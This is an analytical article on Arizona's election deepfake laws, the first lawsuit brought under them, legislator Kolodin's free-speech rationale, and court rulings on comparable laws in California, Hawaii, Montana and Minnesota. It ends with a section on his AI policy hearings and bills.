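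A six-second fake video of Governor Hobbs, posted on X on October 17, 2025, prompted the article. It showed her promising that voters would not recognize their state by the end of her next term. The video drew more than 10,000 views, thanks to a repost by Senator Wendy Rogers, whose amendments had made HB 2394 stricter. The Arizona Capitol Times said it violated neither of the 2024 laws. SB 1359 did not apply because the next election was nine months away. HB 2394 does not prohibit deepfakes, but Hobbs might have been able to ask a court for a declaration under it. To get one quickly, she would have had to show something like irreparable harm to her reputation, because the 180-day period before the primary did not begin until January. There is no sign that she sued.

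Joseph Chaplik, who co-sponsored the law, filed the first known lawsuit under it on July 9, 2026. He had left the Arizona House and was running for Congress in the July 21 Republican primary. He sued Conservatives for Effective Government, a Virginia-based super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections independently of candidates), and its treasurer. The complaint concerned two sets of advertisements, according to the Phoenix New Times' *Joseph Chaplik sues for defamation over dark-money PAC's attack ads*.

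One was a video that attacked Chaplik for voting against a 2025 bill on AI-generated sexual images of children. Chaplik had voted against an early version and for the final one, and he called the video defamatory. The other was a set of billboards and street signs with an AI-generated picture of Chaplik in a "Worker Power" T-shirt, standing in front of an empty office building. The signs had a slogan calling him a "job killer" and did not disclose that the picture was AI-generated. Chaplik claimed that they violated sections 16-1023 and 16-1024.

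Chaplik's claim under 16-1023 looks weak. Drivers might believe that he had worn the shirt, but the sign criticized his record, and the definition excludes criticism. His claim under 16-1024 is somewhat stronger because that law exempts only satire and parody. He would still have to show that the group designed the picture to mislead people about something he had said or done. The law required a disclosure on the signs only if the picture met this test, although the Phoenix New Times wrote that the law required one.

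Chaplik asked for damages and an order to stop the advertisements. He cannot get either under section 16-1023, because he is a public figure and the picture is not sexual. The only penalty in section 16-1024 is the daily fine, so he would have to win damages or an order through defamation or another claim. Gregg Leslie, who directs the First Amendment Clinic at Arizona State University, told the newspaper that judges rarely grant such orders in speech cases.

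Under 16-1023, Chaplik could have obtained a preliminary declaration before the primary. If he had asked for one and a judge had received the papers on Thursday, July 9, the ruling would have been due on Monday, July 13. Two days later, the Phoenix New Times reported that the court had neither held nor scheduled a hearing. Most likely, Chaplik had not asked for a preliminary declaration, though the papers may have been slow to reach a judge. No later ruling in the case has come to light.

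Neither the Phoenix New Times nor Leslie could find an earlier case that cited either law. Someone may have filed one unnoticed, since Arizona has 15 counties and most trial court filings get no news coverage. But a candidate who won a declaration would have good reason to publicize it, so probably no one had won one during a campaign.

*Arizona Democratic lawmaker* (Rummel and Barchenger, 2026) describes another dispute over fakes, which arose after Chaplik sued. In September 2026, the Democratic state representative Lorena Austin said that images of a campaign called "Demócratas por Biggs" were deepfakes. The campaign supported Andy Biggs, the Republican candidate for governor. No lawsuit over the images is known, and if everyone in them was invented, nobody could bring one under HB 2394.

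## Kolodin's argument on free speech and AI regulation

Kolodin calls himself a "First Amendment absolutist". In March 2024 he told the Senate Elections Committee that many deepfake bills in other states went too far and that he wanted HB 2394 to be a model that respected free speech, according to Phoenix New Times' *Stop faking it*.

In interviews and hearings that year, Kolodin argued that a convincing deepfake could cause serious disorder. He said that the First Amendment protects lies, but that impersonating someone is a separate wrong. In his view, ordering people to take a fake down would not work online, and a judge with two days to decide might get it wrong. He argued that a court's declaration at least gives the victim an answer, so a legislature should start there and do more only if that fails.

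### How dangerous a convincing fake would be

Before the 2024 session, Kolodin was listening to *The Economist*'s podcast on American politics when the host revealed that an AI imitation of his own voice had just told a story. Kolodin, a longtime listener, told KJZZ that "you could not tell the difference."

In the same interview, Kolodin again discussed the crude fake video of President Biden announcing a draft. He said that if the quality had been slightly better, "there would have been blood in the streets" and he would have grabbed his own rifle.

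The podcast is decent evidence that a cloned voice could fool an attentive listener by then. The prediction of violence is much more speculative. A president cannot restart the draft without Congress, and the White House would have denied the video within hours. HB 2394 would do little here, because an Arizona judge would rule two court days later, and anyone inclined to take up arms would have done so already. The law is better suited to a fake that does its damage slowly and is hard for reporters to check, such as a video of a little-known candidate taking a bribe.

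### Lying and impersonation

Kolodin explained the legal side of his argument during the debate over SB 1359, the labeling law. Marilyn Rodriguez, a lobbyist for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Arizona, told lawmakers she did not expect the bill to survive in court. She said a state can punish fraud, harassment, extortion and true threats. It can also punish people for intentionally misleading voters about how to vote, she said, but not for misleading them about candidates. In her view, speech does not lose its protection just because it is deceptive or made with new technology.

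Fischer reported that Kolodin agreed the First Amendment protects false speech but thought this missed the point. He objected that the maker of a deepfake speaks in another person's name, and compared this to a stranger putting Kolodin's signature on a loan. Rodriguez conceded that this was an issue, but noted that Arizona's crime of criminal impersonation requires an intent to defraud.

The ACLU preferred another bill, SB 1078, which would have extended that crime to computer-generated recordings and images used to defraud or harass. The House passed it 56–0, but it died because the Senate did not approve the final version before the session ended, according to Ventura's *The Current State of Deepfake Laws in Arizona*.

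The loan comparison is only partly convincing. Someone who forges a signature on a loan takes the lender's money and may leave the victim with the debt. A fake video of a candidate usually takes nothing from its viewers, and the harm to the candidate is closer to defamation. Still, Kolodin is right that faking a person's own words differs from telling a lie about them. Voters discount what a candidate's opponents say, but they have good reason to believe what seems to be the candidate's own admission.

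*United States v. Alvarez*, the Supreme Court's decision on lies about military honors, gives Kolodin's argument some support. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in a separate opinion that laws against impersonating public officials usually target acts of impersonation, not mere speech. He added that these laws may require proof that the deceit led somebody to act differently. HB 2394 does not require such proof.

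A Texas case is less helpful to him. Texas had made it a crime to misrepresent the source of a campaign message in order to injure a candidate or influence an election. Prosecutors charged John Stafford, a Democratic activist, over text messages that purported to come from Republican candidates, according to the Federalist Society's *Texas Court Confronts Misleading Political Communications and the First Amendment*. In *Ex Parte John Morgan Stafford* (2024), Texas's highest criminal court struck down the law in an opinion by Judge McClure.

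Stafford was accused of essentially the wrong Kolodin described, but without AI. The Texas law was broader than HB 2394, covering any false source, and it carried criminal penalties, so a narrower civil law might survive. But the case suggests that political speech can be protected even when it involves impersonation, so Kolodin's argument depends heavily on HB 2394 placing little burden on the speaker.

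### Why he stopped at a declaration

Kolodin objected to removal orders on practical grounds, arguing that they would fail. He told Axios that nobody can get a video down once it is online. An Arizona judge might also have no power over someone who posted the video from another state.

Kolodin did not apply this argument to everyone, since HB 2394 allows removal orders for some sexual deepfakes of private people. At a January 2024 hearing, he said that deletion would do little for public figures, whose deepfakes would stay online forever, Arizona Sonoran News reported. A removal order can be useful without reaching every copy, though copies of a famous person's deepfake are probably harder to remove. If most people are watching one post from a popular account, taking it down in the last week of a campaign would greatly reduce the audience.

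The risk of error is a better reason for preferring a declaration to a takedown order. A judge who wrongly orders a genuine video taken down silences true speech, perhaps until after the election. If the judge instead wrongly declares the video fake, it stays up, and voters and reporters can still examine it.

A declaration may not undo much damage, though. Nadya Bliss, the Arizona State University security researcher, told Axios that the harm from disinformation can be extremely hard to reverse even after someone proves it false. A candidate can always say that a video is fake, and a ruling adds confirmation from a neutral party, but it helps only with voters who hear about it and trust the court. Many voters continued to believe the 2020 election was stolen after judges around the country rejected such claims, including those in Kolodin's own case.

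Kolodin presented the law as a first attempt. He told This Is Tucson that lawmakers should begin with "the mildest possible way" of dealing with a problem, and that the Legislature could reassess if that was not enough. His restraint helped win votes. All seventeen House Democrats who voted against SB 1336, a bill to make sharing certain sexual deepfakes a felony, voted for HB 2394 the same day. Others, including Fontes, wanted more from the start. Democratic representative Laura Terech suggested adding disclosure rules like those in Wisconsin and Michigan.

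Hobbs signed SB 1359 a week later, before the Legislature could see how the milder approach worked. Waiting would have produced little evidence, since only one lawsuit was known by mid-2026. That is too few to show whether Arizonans rarely needed HB 2394 or did not think a declaration was worth the trouble.

### Stricter laws in other states

When Hobbs signed HB 2394, Texas already banned deepfake videos meant to harm a candidate or influence an election within 30 days of the vote, with penalties of up to a year in prison and a $4,000 fine. Minnesota banned election deepfakes for 90 days before a vote unless the person shown had consented. A second offense there within five years could bring five years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

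California's laws led to the most detailed ruling so far, *Kohls v. Bonta*. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a political satirist, posted a video labeled as parody in which an AI version of Vice President Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom condemned the video and in September signed two laws on election deepfakes. Kohls sued minutes later, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him. The satirical website The Babylon Bee later joined the case.

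The first law, AB 2839, banned realistic fakes that were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning, along with some fakes about voting. Anyone who received one could sue for damages or a court order against it. Parody was legal only if it was labeled. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked the law provisionally in October 2024. He blocked it permanently in August 2025 in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

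Mendez first found that AB 2839 singled out speech by its subject and viewpoint, because it applied only to elections and punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that flattered one. Courts apply *strict scrutiny* to such laws, which requires the state to have a compelling interest and to use the least restrictive means of serving it.

California passed the first part of this test. Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections, and cited the New Hampshire robocalls as an example. The state failed the second part because defamation and privacy law already gave victims a remedy, and the state had not shown that fact-checking and public education would fail. Mendez suggested narrower options, such as a law against lies about when and where to vote, or one that allowed only candidates who were actually harmed to sue.

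He also objected to the parody label, which would have filled the whole screen in many videos and would "kill the joke". He found the law too vague because the same fake might hurt a candidate with some voters and help with others, and the state's lawyer would not say whether the Harris video broke the law.

California's second law, AB 2655, would have made large platforms remove election deepfakes that users reported. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that Elon Musk's X Corp. was among the challengers. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), Mendez struck the law down because it conflicts with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. He did not rely on the First Amendment.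 California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026, and no decision has been found.

Two more states lost in federal court in 2026. In January the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii (2026) ruled for The Babylon Bee in its challenge to the state's law on deceptive election media. The law, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), covered people who recklessly risked harming a candidate's prospects or changing how people voted. In September a federal judge found that Montana's law requiring disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content was likely unconstitutional, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal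 court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* that the order protects a former legislator and a political action committee.

Minnesota's law has survived longer, but for procedural reasons. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, asked for a preliminary order against it, and the Eighth Circuit turned them down in February 2026. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Chief Judge Colloton (2026) wrote that Kohls had no standing to sue because he labels his videos as parody, which takes them outside the law. Franson could sue because she had shared the Harris video without a label, but she had waited more than sixteen months to ask for the order and had also voted for the law.

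The court did not decide whether the law was constitutional. In March the plaintiffs asked the full Eighth Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*. The February opinion mentions evidence that a sitting governor and a sitting US senator had believed the Harris video was realistic, which supports Kolodin's worry about deception.

### What the rulings mean for Arizona

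In the 2026 article *Don't California My Arizona*, Wilson and Woynerowski, two lawyers at the firm Holtzman Vogel, cite California's defeat as proof that Arizona did better. They urge other states to copy Arizona and write that its two laws pass "constitutional muster". No court is known to have ruled on either law. Ventura, then a law student, was more cautious, writing that the laws were likely narrow enough but that their constitutionality was uncertain.

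The article also gets some details wrong. It says Arizona's rules apply only in the 90 days before an election, but only SB 1359 has that limit. It also says AB 2839 could not be applied to the AI videos supporting Spencer Pratt in the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race because a court had blocked the law, but Mendez's order protects only Kohls, The Babylon Bee and a third plaintiff from enforcement.

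SB 1359 has more in common with the laws that lost in court than the article suggests. It compels speakers to add a label, and it covers only deepfakes meant to injure a candidate's reputation, the one-sidedness that Mendez criticized. Its exemption for unlabeled parody and its small fines are advantages over AB 2839. But the Hawaii and Montana cases also concerned disclosure rules, so requiring a label does not guarantee that a law will survive a court challenge.

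HB 2394 is in a stronger position. It protects any Arizona citizen, its definition does not depend on whether a fake hurts or helps a candidate, and only the person impersonated can sue. In most cases nobody has to delete or label anything. A declaration also resembles the fact-checking Mendez recommended, except that a court does it.

That exception could matter. Mendez ended his order by quoting an old Supreme Court opinion, which said the country's founders "did not trust any government to separate the true from the false". A judge who issues a declaration under HB 2394 makes that distinction. The publisher also has to hire a lawyer and defend the video, possibly in the last weeks of a campaign. In 2016 a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's system for ruling on false campaign statements, partly because opponents could time complaints to disrupt a campaign. Arizona's law doesn't threaten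 offenders with prosecution, as Ohio's did, but the burden of answering a complaint is similar.

Courts may not test HB 2394 for a long time. Kohls could sue California's attorney general because state officials enforced the laws there. No official enforces HB 2394, so a First Amendment challenge will probably arise only if a defendant raises one in a lawsuit. Arizona is in the Ninth Circuit, along with California, Hawaii and Montana, and a First Amendment ruling from that court would bind federal judges in the state. But the pending appeal concerns what platforms must do, and HB 2394 exempts platforms.

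### Jobs, chatbots and the limits of a part-time legislature

In November 2025, Kolodin chaired a hearing on AI and elections held by a House committee on election integrity. He opened by asking whether Arizona should regulate AI, whether now was the time, and what the rules would look like. MacDonald-Evoy (2025) reported in *Arizona lawmakers consider election threats posed by AI* that none of the major AI companies had agreed to send anyone, so Kolodin announced a "whistleblower", which turned out to be ChatGPT, and he and another Republican questioned it.

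David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the committee that the main fears about AI and elections "have not materialized" and that much of the use had been parody or satire. He wanted the state to rely on existing laws against fraud and harassment. Diane Cooke of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, favored rules for marking AI-made content as synthetic. Both supported public education.

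Connor Leahy, who runs the AI research firm Conjecture, wanted a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people. Kolodin asked whether that was realistic, since other countries could build it anyway. He joked that he would not have to worry about his stocks if everybody was dead, and said that jobs and elections were more the Legislature's business.

The joke doesn't address how likely extinction is. Kolodin's point about other countries is more serious and resembles his case for HB 2394. An Arizona court can issue a declaration without help from the person who posted a video in another state, but Arizona alone cannot stop companies elsewhere from building superintelligence.

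By February 2026 Kolodin was predicting enormous job losses, citing a consensus at meetings he had held on AI that 40 to 60 percent or more of jobs would go within ten years. He said this would be "a catastrophe for the state of Arizona" unless people had another way to support themselves. *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can't keep pace* (Sievers, 2026) also cites the International Monetary Fund, which found that AI could affect about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies but expected it to assist workers in about half of those. Kolodin also said AI had doubled his own productivity as a lawyer and saved him from hiring another one.

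He responded with House Bill 2409, which would create a voluntary program of summer classes on using AI safely and using it in a small business. The state's education department would run the program, and volunteers would teach the classes. A House committee passed the bill on party lines, and Democrats objected that it gave the department no money. Starting with the mildest remedy made sense for deepfakes because a stronger one might silence lawful speech. That concern is no reason to keep job training small, and volunteer summer classes are a very modest response to the loss of half the state's jobs.

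The same committee voted 6–0 for his House Bill 2410, which would keep a person's conversation with an AI system out of court if the law would protect the same conversation with a lawyer, doctor or member of the clergy. Kolodin argued that people need to be frank to get good advice. The comparison is incomplete because those professionals have duties of confidentiality and a chatbot's operator may not.

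It is unclear whether either bill became law, and no later statement on AI from his campaign for secretary of state is known.

Kolodin said HB 2410 would let courts work out the details case by case, because AI changes too fast for a legislature that meets for only part of the year. This is consistent with HB 2394, which also leaves the hard decisions to judges. But in 2024 he defended a minimal law by arguing that the Legislature could strengthen it later. That argument is weaker if the Legislature is too slow to keep up with AI.
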